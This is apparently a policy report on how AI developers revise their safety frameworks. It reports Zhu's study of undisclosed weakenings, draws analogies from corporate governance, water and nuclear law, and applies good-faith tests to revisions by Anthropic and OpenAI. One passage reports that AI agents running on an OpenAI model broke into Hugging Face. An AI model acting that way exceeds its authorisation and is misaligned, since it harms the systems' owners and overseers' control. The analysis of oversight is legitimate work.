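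Companies gave no explanation for 17 percent of departures. In the researchers' summary of a typical provision, about 90 of every 100 companies comply, two depart from it without explanation, six give an unconvincing explanation and two give a genuine one.

The researchers counted an explanation as good if it included specific facts about the company that a reader could check. The engineering company BBA met this standard when it explained that it had not named a senior independent director because three new directors had joined within a year and it wanted the board to settle first. Reuters, which had not named one either, fell short because it said only that it considered the appointment "unnecessary at present". The researchers did not assess whether the reasons made business sense, so the number of sound explanations may be even lower.

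Companies that complied with a provision and then stopped are the closest equivalent to a developer that loosens a commitment. Most of them gave no explanation. In the whole sample, the researchers found only one company that gave a specific, checkable reason for a departure that wasn't temporary.

Shareholders seemed to take little notice of the explanations. Companies that complied or gave specific explanations returned over 12 percent a year more than companies that explained themselves badly or not at all, after adjustment for company size and book value relative to market price. Investors who read the explanations could have profited from this gap, and the researchers take its persistence as a sign that few did. They did not control for the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, so the true gap may be smaller.

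The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and explained the departures poorly or not at all. Shareholders apparently did not object while profits were good. They pressed for change only after Morrison took over a rival in 2004 and issued its first profit warning in 106 years. The company appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005.

More recent evidence from the FRC is better but still mixed. The number of sampled companies that reported at least one departure fell from 73 in 2022 to 25 in 2025. It then rose to 39 out of 100 in the first review under the 2024 Code, the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). The regulator found some clear explanations that covered risks and remedies, but said the quality was inconsistent and needed to improve. It also said the number of departures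 matters less than how well companies explain them. That is reasonable, especially since a low number can be misleading. Mondaq mentions past concerns that some companies claimed full compliance despite departing from a provision.

### What developers must disclose when they change a framework

Two of the new AI rules require developers to explain changes to their safety frameworks. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must assess their framework at least every twelve months. They must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed.

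SB 53 does not define "material modification", and neither set of rules requires a developer to list every commitment it has changed. A developer can probably satisfy both with a general account of what it revised and why.

Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening without change logs and reasons. While the researchers were scoring frameworks, xAI and Google DeepMind published new versions. xAI had promised in February 2025 that outside experts would test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". Either company might have had a good reason, such as learning that the original commitment was badly designed. A company may also simplify its public text while improving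 what it does internally.

### How many changes developers announce

*Silent Revision*, published in September 2026 by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, measures how often this happens. Zhu collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks, and the companies' own accounts of each revision. He then compared twelve pairs of successive versions from the seven developers that had published more than one, tracking 710 commitments, including those that appeared only in the newer version.

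He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

| Classification | Example | Share of material changes |
|---|---|---|
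| Announced | Meta's change log says that its response to a High-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | 36% |
| Partially announced | Microsoft's change log mentions "adjusting" how often it reviews its framework, but not that reviews went from every six months to every twelve | 34% |
| Silent | OpenAI's twelve-item list omits that a commitment to enable outside research and government access became discretionary | 30% |

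The eight pairs for which the developer published some account contained 392 material changes. Zhu classed 64 percent of these as silent on his strict measure, which includes partly announced changes, and 30 percent on his lenient measure, which excludes them. Both figures depend on how finely he divided the text. If one changelog sentence covers three related commitments, counting them separately can turn one omission into three. When Zhu grouped the changes by section, the strict figure fell to 49 percent and the lenient one to 20 percent.

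The other four pairs are all from xAI, and Zhu found no account of any of those revisions. The latest, from June 2026, made 44 material changes when SB 53 was already in force. Whether the law required a justification depends partly on what it counts as a material modification.

Some edits are even harder to notice. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with an edited file that had the same version number, and readers who had not kept the old file had nothing to compare it with. One edit removed the words that covered models matching the best existing ones, so the framework applied only to models that exceeded them.

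### Which way the commitments moved

Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share stays between 67 and 78 percent whichever developer is left out, so no single company explains the pattern. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, but the share is still 70 percent without them.

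The figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If they count as changes too, weakenings make up slightly under half of the total. Developers added many commitments while mostly loosening the ones they already had. Karnofsky's view that the first versions were too strict could explain this, but so could commercial pressure.

Weakenings were also less visible than strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 percent, a gap too small to mean much. So developers described weakenings more vaguely, but were not much more likely to omit them altogether. The evidence is weaker than the 392 changes might suggest, because the comparison includes only 54 strengthenings and changes made in the same rewrite are not independent.

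A reader who relies on the changelog gets too favourable a picture, whether or not its writers meant to hide anything. Zhu does not infer that they did. They may simply be proudest of what they have added.

### How far to trust the figures

A system based on Anthropic's Claude did the first pass of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows, checked 45 of the others, changed one of those 45, and accepted the rest. Claude repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined 249 rows where at least one repeat differed from his coding. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 rows.

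These two models' classifications closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and in which direction they went. On whether a company had announced a change, they matched his three-way classification only 76 percent of the time, and most of the disagreements were about whether a change was fully or partly announced. When Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, he decided that many changes he had called silent were partly announced, which lowered the lenient figure from 53 to 30 percent but barely changed the strict one.

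No human apart from Zhu coded anything independently, and he had also designed the rules and formed the hypothesis. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, but the finding that most changes weaken commitments holds without Anthropic's revisions. The study doesn't include a comparison with other industries, so nobody knows whether 64 percent is unusually high.

### What carries over to AI

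When a British company departs from a provision of the Code, the provision stays in place. If the departure continues, the company has to explain it again in the next annual report, and readers can compare the company with those that comply. An AI developer departs from its own earlier text and then replaces it. The developer explains the change once, if at all, and is then measured against the weaker version.

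A shared code would fix this. The EU's code of practice comes closest to one, although its signatories still write their own frameworks. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry could also serve as a default if other developers adopted them and each developer reported every year where it fell short and why.

The lack of anyone like a voting shareholder is harder to fix. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost 2026) draws on an account in which accountability requires three things: people can see what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. British shareholders have the annual report, the general meeting and a vote on the directors. The public gets a developer's framework and perhaps its reasons, but has no meeting at which to question them and no vote. A developer's own shareholders do not fill this gap, because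 they may profit from a release whose risks fall on other people.

British shareholders often ignored companies' explanations, even though they had votes. In AI, critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz and Ryan Greenblatt read revisions closely but cannot vote anyone out, though their criticism can still embarrass a company. The AI Office can also examine the updates it receives.

Morrison's shareholders acted after the profit warnings, when the company could still appoint new directors and recover. But if people start reading an AI developer's explanations only after a catastrophe, it will be too late to repair the harm.

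### Why reasons need a list of changes

Comply-or-explain codes have numbered provisions, and a company that departs from one, such as the provision on the chair's tenure, has to identify it. Readers can then see which departure each reason is meant to justify. SB 53 requires a justification but has no equivalent set of numbered provisions, so a developer can explain one change at length and omit many others.

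Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy shows how a company can explain its main change at length and leave others undisclosed. Stelling and colleagues cite it as proof that a company can revise its framework openly, because Anthropic gave extensive reasons for dropping the pause commitment. Its account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words. But Zhu counts 86 material changes, of which Anthropic did not disclose 58 by a strict measure and 27 by a lenient one. One of those 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits to its compliance framework without saying so in its account. Stelling and colleagues are right about the main change, but readers of the account could not judge whether the same reasons justified the changes it left out.

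Across the eight pairs, silence was only weakly related to the length of the account. It was lower when the company published more separate items, though eight pairs are too few to be sure. The legal duties have not made an obvious difference. The strict figure was 60 percent for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent for the five after.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would be enough. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of its policy, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes. The redline showed all five, but Anthropic's written summaries did not fully identify two of them.

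A redline marks a corrected comma and a deleted safeguard in the same way, and it gives no reasons for the changes. Readers need a list of the material changes with a reason for each, and the old text to check the list against. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts it, so outsiders cannot verify the entries.

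Suppose the company in the invented nerve-agent example cuts its filter test from 200 hours to 20. An entry that followed the British and European lists might read:

*Filter test: reduced from 200 hours to 20 (weaker). In our last 40 tests, every successful attack came within ten hours. We will use the time saved to test each filter against three teams instead of one. The board approved the change on 3 March. We will restore the longer test if any attack succeeds after hour 15.*

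Outsiders could dispute almost every part of this entry. They could ask to see the 40 tests, or argue that a patient attacker would need more than 20 hours. If the entry said only that the company had "updated its testing requirements to reflect experience", they would have nothing to dispute.

Lists like this would also show where flexibility is worth keeping. For each provision of the British code, Arcot and colleagues compared how many departures companies explained specifically with how many they did not explain at all. Unexplained departures were more common for three provisions, including the minimum share of non-executive directors. The researchers suggested making that minimum compulsory, since companies made little good use of the freedom to depart from it. A regulator could make the same comparison for AI commitments. If developers often loosened one kind of commitment and could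 rarely give a specific reason, they would lose little from a law against loosening it.

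## Laws that forbid weakening except on listed grounds

A factory that wants to put more pollution into an American river can have its limit loosened only if its case fits a ground that Congress listed in advance. Governments that cut economic and social rights face a similar burden under a UN treaty. American nuclear plants follow a milder procedure for changing promises they made voluntarily. A British company, by contrast, may depart from its governance code for any reason it is willing to publish.

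### Discharge permits under the Clean Water Act

A plant that pipes waste into American waters needs a permit, which limits each pollutant and lasts for at most five years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or a state agency issues it. Under section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act, which Congress added in 1987, the agency may not weaken a limit when it renews or modifies the permit, except on certain grounds. (Water lawyers call any weakening "backsliding", even when the law allows it.)

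Some of these limits began as one official's professional judgement, because no national standard yet existed for the industry. If EPA later issues a laxer national standard, regulators still can't relax the plant's limit just to match it. They need one of the grounds listed in the U.S. Code (2018). The table gives these grounds with invented equivalents for an AI developer.

| Ground | What must be true | Invented AI equivalent |
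|---|---|---|
| Altered plant | Substantial changes since the permit justify a weaker limit | The developer has retrained the model without the dangerous knowledge |
| New information | It was unavailable when the agency issued the permit and would have justified a weaker limit then | A study finds that one filter never stopped an attack the others missed |
| Mistake | The agency made a technical error or misread the law | A threshold rests on an arithmetical error |
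| Outside events | The holder doesn't control them and has no reasonable remedy | An earthquake destroys a secure data centre |
| Permit modification | The holder has obtained one under certain other sections of the Act | A regulator has granted an exemption |
| Failure despite proper operation | The holder installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still missed the limit | The developer built the required safeguard, and it fell short |

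The condition on new information would be a good test of a developer's claim that it wrote its first rules in ignorance. The developer would have to show that the weaker rule would have been right in 2023, had the developer known then what it knows now. A rival's sudden progress in 2026 would probably not meet the condition, because it is a later event and not a fact the developer missed in 2023.

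Revised regulations, guidance and test methods don't count as new information. This stops a plant from avoiding a limit by switching to a more lenient test. For AI, this exclusion might be too strict, because some of the developers' early tests were poor.

One ground for relaxing a limit is that the plant has tried to meet it and failed despite proper operation. Even then, the agency may relax the limit only to the level the plant actually achieved. Under the same rule, an AI developer that declared a safeguard infeasible before building it would not qualify.

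None of the grounds mentions competitors, and cost matters only indirectly, through other provisions of the Act. A developer that argued its rivals' conduct was an outside event would also have to show that the conduct made a weaker limit necessary. EPA's example of such an event is an act of God.

Even when one of the listed grounds applies, the agency may not set a limit weaker than the current national standard for the industry, or one that would make the water fail its quality standard.

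### How EPA decides a request

James Elder's *Interim Guidance on Implementation of Section 402(o) Anti-backsliding Rules*, a memorandum from the head of EPA's water permits office, works through sample requests for looser discharge limits. In one, a factory may discharge 1,000 milligrams of suspended solids per litre but discharges 6,000. It asks for a limit of 6,000, on the ground that it installed the required equipment, ran it properly and still could not comply. The national standard for its industry would allow 6,000. But the river already fails its quality standard for solids, and will keep failing unless the factory meets the old limit.

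EPA says no. The factory may well have a valid ground, but the floor overrides it. Being unable to comply might excuse the factory from blame for the past, but it doesn't entitle the factory to pollute the river in future.

In another sample case, a town's sewage works meets its ammonia limit, and the river meets its standard. New information about flow levels indicates that the river would still be clean enough under a weaker limit. EPA says the state can "possibly" relax the limit. To do so based on the new information, the state would also have to cut ammonia from other sources, because the Act requires a net reduction in pollution for limits like this one. But a separate provision lets the state relax the limit if its policy against degrading clean water allows it.

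That separate provision is the weak point of the scheme. Congress had merged a House bill and a Senate bill, and Elder admits that the parts are difficult to reconcile. EPA had to decide whether a plant must satisfy both sets of exceptions, and it decided that one is enough. So a revised water quality standard, which does not count as new information under the list, can still justify a weaker limit under the other provision. A state can even reclassify the river for a less demanding use, which lowers the floor. The factory in the first sample could get its weaker limit that way, but only if the state decided to reclassify the river.

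EPA also applies the rule to limits that have not yet taken effect, unless someone is formally challenging them. Anthropic withdrew its commitments on higher safety levels before any of them came due, and a polluter in the same position would have needed a listed ground.

### Cuts to economic and social rights

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty from 1966, covers rights such as health care, housing and education. Poor countries can't provide all of these at once, so the treaty commits each state to move towards them progressively, using the maximum resources available to it. This gives states a lot of discretion, much as a revisable safety framework gives a developer discretion. In 1990, the committee of eighteen independent experts that monitors the treaty narrowed that discretion in its General Comment 3.

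The comment requires a state that deliberately moves backwards to consider the step most carefully and justify it fully by reference to all the rights in the treaty and the full use of its resources. It also sets a minimum core. If significant numbers of people lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic education, the state is presumed to be in breach unless it shows that it made every effort to meet these needs first. In a 2008 comment on social security, the committee said expressly that the state has the burden of proof, and that it would look at whether the people affected had taken part in the decision and whether anyone independent had reviewed it.

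Many governments cut spending after the financial crisis. In May 2012 the committee's chair wrote to all the states in the treaty and set out conditions for such cuts:

- They are temporary and last only as long as the crisis.
- They are necessary and proportionate, meaning that any other policy, or doing nothing, would be worse for the rights in the treaty.
- They do not discriminate, and they do not fall disproportionately on disadvantaged people.
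- They protect the minimum core of each right at all times.

The definition of necessity is the most useful part for AI. A developer would have to show that keeping its commitment would be worse for safety, not only for the company, just as a government can't establish necessity by showing that a cut helps the budget. Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would let careless rivals take the lead is the right kind of argument, but the company would still have to prove it. The condition on time would have been harder to meet, since Anthropic removed its pause commitment without saying what would lead it to restore the commitment in full.

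The committee reviewed the United Kingdom in 2016. It was seriously concerned that austerity since 2010 had hit disadvantaged people disproportionately, and that the government had never comprehensively assessed the combined effect of its cuts. It recommended reversing the benefit cuts Parliament had passed that year. The government went ahead with them, and from April 2017 it limited one of the main payments for children to a family's first two children. The committee can interpret the treaty and criticise a government, but it can't overrule one. It also usually reviews cuts years after people have felt them, which would be much too late for an AI release.

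The conditions are also looser than a list of grounds. A government that closes hospitals and opens clinics can deny that it has moved backwards, and so can a developer that replaces a pause with public reports. EPA rarely has this problem because it can compare numerical limits, and a limit of 6,000 milligrams is weaker than one of 1,000.

### Voluntary commitments by nuclear plants

The closest match to a safety framework is in nuclear power. Operators of American reactors must obey Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules and the terms of their licences. They also make regulatory commitments, which are written promises to the NRC to take specific actions that no rule requires. For example, an operator might promise to change a procedure after an incident.

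By the 1990s the industry thought these promises had become too rigid. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for Managing NRC Commitment Changes* (1999), or NEI 99-04, reports that operators sometimes hesitated to change a commitment even when safety justified it, because they feared the NRC would disapprove and found the process burdensome. Karnofsky has the same worry about safety frameworks. The institute, which represents the industry, proposed five questions for an operator to ask before changing a commitment.

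| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Do regulations already prescribe how to change it? | Follow them, which may mean getting approval first |
| 2. Is the change significant to safety? | Drop it, or discuss it with the NRC and get any approval needed |
| 3. Did the operator promise to get back into compliance with a binding rule by a certain date? | Justify any new date and tell the NRC before the old one passes, or else keep the old date or apply for relief |
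| 4. Did the NRC rely on the commitment, for instance in a safety evaluation? | If the plant hasn't carried it out yet, tell the NRC before the promised date; if it has, report the change in a periodic summary |
| 5. Was the commitment meant to stop a fault from recurring? | Report the change in the summary if the revised commitment is still needed for that; if not, no notice is required |

To answer the second question, the operator first asks whether the change could stop equipment, or the staff who look after it, from doing a safety job. If so, it asks whether the change would significantly raise the probability or consequences of an accident it has already studied, make a new kind of accident possible, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. If any of these is true, the operator must drop the change or take it to the NRC.

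The operator records its reasons on a form, usually in a sentence or two. If it doesn't have to tell the NRC about a change, it must keep the form for the life of the plant, so an inspector can find it later.

NRC (2000) accepted the guideline as one suitable method but did not make it compulsory. The industry has since written a revision, according to the title of the NRC's *Fee Exemption Request for Review and Endorsement of NEI 99-04, Rev. 1* (2023). In the guideline, the Nuclear Energy Institute suggests that operators periodically review their commitments, concentrating on those with a major impact on costs. This is sensible management, but it also means operators look hardest for reasons to loosen the commitments that are most expensive to keep.

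### What the nuclear auditors found

The system is safe only if nothing essential depends on a promise the operator can change. NRC (2013) instructs staff not to base any part of a safety approval on a commitment, because commitments are not legally binding. If staff need to rely on one, they must turn it into a licence condition or put it in a document with its own legal controls. They also audit each operator's handling of commitments every three years, checking at least ten commitments, including some the operator has changed.

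The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Licensee Commitments* (2011) found that staff treated commitments inconsistently in practice. Of 30 staff members, 27 percent thought regulatory decisions could rest on commitments, and some said they would not have approved a particular request without a commitment. About half the project managers interviewed would not physically check that a plant had kept its commitments, although their supervisors all thought project managers should.

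The NRC also kept no list of the commitments it had received and relied on operators to supply one. Staff estimated that each plant made 3 to 10 new commitments a year. That is roughly 200 to 650 a year across the 65 plants the NRC had audited by early 2010. Staff said the NRC had issued no formal notices for unfulfilled commitments since 2007. Without its own list, the NRC could not easily tell whether this was because operators had kept nearly all their commitments. It later told its auditors where to look for commitments and to search for any that should have been binding.

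### One change under three sets of rules

Suppose again that a developer cuts the test of its nerve-agent filters from 200 hours to 20 because every successful attack in 40 tests came in the first ten hours.

| | Clean Water Act | UN covenant | Nuclear commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A public agency, before the change | The developer, with a committee's review later | The developer, unless it finds the change significant to safety |
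| What the developer must show | The 40 tests are new and would have justified 20 hours from the start | Keeping the longer test would be worse for safety | The shorter test does not significantly reduce the margin of safety |
| What must survive | Any legal minimum for filters | Basic protection against mass harm | Binding rules and licence conditions |

In all three, the developer has to justify the loosening, and it knows beforehand what the justification must contain. Wanting to launch next month is not one of the grounds in the table. But under the nuclear procedure the developer would answer the questions itself, so the burden of proof would do little to constrain it, because it could persuade itself that the margin was hardly affected.

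### What AI would need

The most important thing missing is an outside body with the power to refuse a change. California's law requires developers to justify a change after they make it, but doesn't require them to get approval. The EU's AI Office already receives developers' frameworks and updates, so it could keep the register that the NRC lacked. An independent body created by the companies could also be given the power to refuse changes, if the companies could not dismiss its members or overrule it.

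Such a body would have to work quickly. A polluter can wait months for a decision, but developers release models every few months and may have to follow a useless rule while they wait. To save time, the body could use the nuclear questions and require approval only for changes that might raise a known risk, create a new one or reduce a safety margin. Developers could make minor changes at once and report them later, but the outside body should make the final decision on which changes are minor.

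The Clean Water Act also depends on measurable limits. The minimum would need to specify tests or equipment, such as "twenty hours of expert attack", because a term like "acceptable risk" can't be measured. Someone other than the developer would have to write it, since a developer that wrote its own minimum could also lower it.

A ban on weakening could also lead developers to promise less. Water law largely avoids this problem because an agency sets the limits, so a factory can't get a laxer permit by promising less. For AI, a regulator could write a few minimum safeguards and forbid developers to weaken them except on listed grounds. Developers could then change their more ambitious voluntary promises under something like the nuclear procedure, unless a regulator had left a danger unregulated because of those promises.

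## Tests for good-faith revision, applied to four cases

No outside body could have blocked any of the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2025 and 2026, so anyone judging whether a company revised its framework in good faith has to rely on what it published and when. Critics, researchers and the companies themselves have suggested tests, but none can reveal a motive. At best, a company correcting a mistake will pass them more often than one escaping an inconvenient rule.

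### Six tests and where they come from

Karnofsky wants people to judge a revision by whether the new rule is better than the old one, without presuming that the change is bad or harmless.

Mowshowitz cares more about timing. He thinks a company that has decided to break a commitment should say so as soon as possible, and certainly before it needs the exemption. Stelling and colleagues say the difference between adaptation and weakening matters most when a change comes close to a high-stakes decision to release a model. They also want change logs that include reasons, and Zhu's *Silent Revision* adds that the log should cover every material change and its direction.

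Williams and Freund warmed to version 3.0 partly because they think the Risk Reports and the Roadmap help compensate for the pause commitment Anthropic removed. They don't offer this as a general test, but it is easy to turn into one.

Another test is whether someone without a stake approved the change. Anthropic sets a strict standard of independence for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, who can't have a financial interest in the company or be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone who works there. It doesn't apply this standard to the people who approve changes to the policy itself.

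The sixth test comes from the same document. Anthropic expects to change its Roadmap as it learns, but will strive not to make a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. It wants the Roadmap to force it to do work that can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities. Anthropic wrote this standard only for the Roadmap, so applying it to other commitments or to earlier changes extends it beyond its original scope.

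| Test | What it can catch | How an honest company could fail | How a dishonest company could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merits: the new rule is better | A change that saves money and lowers safety | Its best evidence is confidential | It argues well and holds back the contrary evidence |
| Timing: the change comes before the rule applies | A last-minute escape | It finds the flaw only when it tries to comply | It foresees the conflict and revises a year ahead |
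| Disclosure: the company lists and explains every change | A quiet deletion | It overlooks a few edits in a long rewrite | It lists everything and gives plausible reasons |
| Replacement: something makes up for the lost protection | A protection that simply disappears | The old protection did nothing, so there is nothing to replace | It adds reports that cost little and stop nothing |
| Independence: someone without a stake approves | Executives excusing themselves | No qualified outsider is available in time | It picks a friendly reviewer or shows them too little |
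| Execution: the company isn't lowering a goal just because it missed it | Moving the bar after falling short | The goal turns out to be impossible | It finds a second reason for lowering the goal |

### Further tests

All six tests assume that the company has edited a rule, but a company can also loosen one by not following it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compares companies' conduct with their published promises, which can catch this kind of loosening. Fortune (2026) reports that in February the group accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI placed at its High level for cybersecurity. Such comparisons work badly when the promise is vague, because the company and its critics can then cite the same sentence.

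The LessWrong post *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* suggests another check: whether an outsider could tell that a model had crossed the threshold. It criticises OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improving AI as too permissive and impossible to measure. It proposes instead a halt once models succeed half the time at tasks that take people two months, as measured by METR's method and judged by an independent body. A company could pass this check with a threshold that is easy to measure but much too high.

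Chris Painter of METR raised a similar concern about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. He liked its emphasis on public reporting but worried about losing thresholds that trigger action. He told *Time*, in comments that Mowshowitz quotes, that he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger builds up slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. After a revision, then, people can ask whether any event would still make the company stop.

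The legal precedents suggest three more tests. These are inferences, since no court or regulator has applied them to a safety framework.

- Under American water law's condition on new information, the weaker rule must be one that would have been right from the start, had its authors known what the company knows now.
- Under the notice rules in the Pacific Bell and Iceland cases, a company should not be able to use a revision to avoid a delay it already faces.
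- Under the UN committee's conditions for cuts, a loosening should last no longer than the problem that justifies it.

### The four changes side by side

"Open" means that the public record doesn't settle the matter.

| Test | OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | Anthropic narrows ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Anthropic removes its pause commitment, February 2026 | OpenAI applies its Critical threshold, 2026 |
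|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merits | Mixed: defensible for modest persuasion, not for the old Critical level | Open: depends on how many employees the exclusion covers | Mixed: a good case against a long pause alone, a weaker one against any binding substitute | Open: OpenAI has not published the full standard it used |
| Timing | Pass: its models were one level below the trigger | Fail: eight days before the release of Opus 4 | Mixed: early for the higher safety levels, late for the lower research threshold | Fail: OpenAI set its requirements once Astra might have crossed |
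| Disclosure | Mixed: announced, but without saying which criteria persuasion fails | Mostly pass: logged with specific reasons, but no headcount | Mixed: the main change explained at length, many others left out | Mixed: prompt updates, but no date or author for the standard |
| Replacement | Fail: the other rules it cited already existed | Mixed: two-person approval stayed, but nothing new covered insiders | Mixed: new reports and goals, but few conditions for stopping | Mixed: strict new controls instead of a full halt |
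| Independence | Open: no record of who outside OpenAI, if anyone, agreed | Fail: the board decides and the Trust only advises | Fail: the board decided and the Trust only advised | Fail: OpenAI's leaders decided, though outsiders tested the model |
| Execution | Pass: no persuasion safeguard had come due | Open: Anthropic has not said whether it met the old standard | Mixed: it doubted it could deliver the safeguards, but also argued against pausing | Leans fail: the standard was late, and OpenAI then stopped only part of the work |

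Counting the passes would be misleading, because some tests are much easier to pass than others. Suppose 90 percent of honest companies publish a full list of changes, and 60 percent of dishonest ones do too. An observer who starts out thinking a company is as likely to be honest as not should raise that to only 60 percent on seeing a full list, but lower it to 20 percent on seeing a partial one. A costly test works the other way. If half of honest companies would hold back a model while they waited for outside approval, and only 5 percent of dishonest ones would, then a company that waits is about 91 percent likely to be honest. One that doesn't wait is still about 34 percent likely to be honest. (All these figures are invented.)

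### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI does best on timing. No model had reached the level at which persuasion would have blocked a release, so OpenAI wasn't escaping a delay. But the same revision made later models harder to judge, because it dropped the Low and Medium levels. OpenAI explained in the change log that these levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. The release rule could work without them, since anything above Medium was High, but outsiders knew from the published Medium rating that persuasion was one level below the one that would block a release.

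Mowshowitz warned readers at the time not to rely on that change log because it was incomplete. Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the update and that several praised OpenAI for releasing it voluntarily. That praise is fair, but publishing a framework is one of the easier tests to pass.

The failure on replacement is more serious. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 framework also had a dedicated workstream for finding new kinds of risk, a commitment they find almost entirely missing from current frameworks. A strong process for adding risks would have made it safer to remove one, because OpenAI could have restored persuasion if the evidence changed. The evidence changed within about a year, but OpenAI brought manipulation back only in its compliance document, without a threshold.

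### Anthropic's narrower security standard

The May 2025 amendment has the worst timing of the four and one of the best explanations. In its changelog, Anthropic named the two groups it was excluding, stated what the old wording had excluded, and gave a reason for each of the two dangers the standard addressed. It claimed that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model do not significantly affect the risk, though Greenblatt suspected the excluded group was large.

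Anthropic cites no new discovery in the entry. It argued from how an attack would work, and it could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard. Under the water-law test, it would therefore have to call the old rule a mistake rather than say that new information had made it outdated. The rule may have been a mistake, but that makes the timing harder to explain, because the approaching release is the only obvious reason for Anthropic to have found the mistake in May.

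Karnofsky has since written that some people believed Anthropic was aiming to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to the weights, and that this would have been unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having". If Anthropic lowered the goal because it couldn't meet it in time, the change fails the execution test. But Karnofsky was describing confusion about the goal, and he does not say that lack of time was why Anthropic amended it. A two-week notice period would have made the reason less important, because Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard or release Opus 4 a few days late.

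### Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment

Whether Anthropic announced this change early depends on when it made the decision. Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved the rewrite only "very recently", so the company published it soon after the vote. But staff were discussing a similar change in January 2025, and the revisions Anthropic issued that March and May both kept the promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

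Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that there was no such moment. He wrote that nobody had settled what a "commitment" meant, and that the early versions had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". This is believable, since companies often reach decisions gradually. It also shows a weakness in the timing test, because a company that decides nothing formally until the final vote will always appear to have disclosed promptly. Anthropic could have said in mid-2025 that it was reconsidering the pause, even without knowing how the discussion would end.

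On disclosure, Anthropic gave version 3.0, its largest revision, a shorter changelog entry than it gave any earlier revision. The entry describes the version as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate announcement for a summary.

The replacement is also weaker than it looks. Williams and Freund observe that the information in the Risk Reports is broadly what companies are already expected to report to regulators under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic still adds something by publishing its reasoning, but a company can't claim full credit for replacing a voluntary promise with something the law partly requires. Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even the commitments it kept, such as its ASL-3 protections.

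Later conduct can also be evidence. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic's pause on general releases, announced on 30 November, could become such a case, but by early December it had lasted only days.

### OpenAI's handling of its Critical threshold

OpenAI had not edited its framework when it released Astra, so comparing its conduct with the text is more useful than comparing two versions. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The framework actually said "halt", but only for models that had reached Critical, and OpenAI had not yet found that Astra had. A separate passage also required extra safeguards during development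 for models that OpenAI only forecast would reach that level, and called for "extreme caution" with them. Doubt about whether Astra had reached Critical therefore excused OpenAI at most from halting development. It still had to add the extra safeguards, and it did.

OpenAI had at least sixteen months before Astra to write the missing standard. In April 2025, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach but still didn't supply the standard. In July, after agents running on another OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the company's models appeared to have already crossed the Critical threshold. The incident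 doesn't prove that they had, because one successful intrusion falls short of what the threshold describes, but it was a clear warning that the standard was overdue.

OpenAI does better on openness. It concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability, and told the public the next day. It also promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model, and later said it intended to involve outside organisations as its approach developed. None of this gave outsiders a say in whether the safeguards were good enough, but giving them a role in writing the new framework would improve on how OpenAI set its requirements in August.

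### Where the tests conflict

A company that revises a commitment early passes the timing test, but it gives up the evidence it would have gained by trying to comply. Anthropic will never know whether a pause required by its 2023 policy would have alarmed governments or whether they would have ignored it. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked risk before the experiments in which models outperformed professional persuaders. A company that waits has better evidence, but by then it also has a commercial reason to loosen the commitment, because it has a finished model and a launch date.

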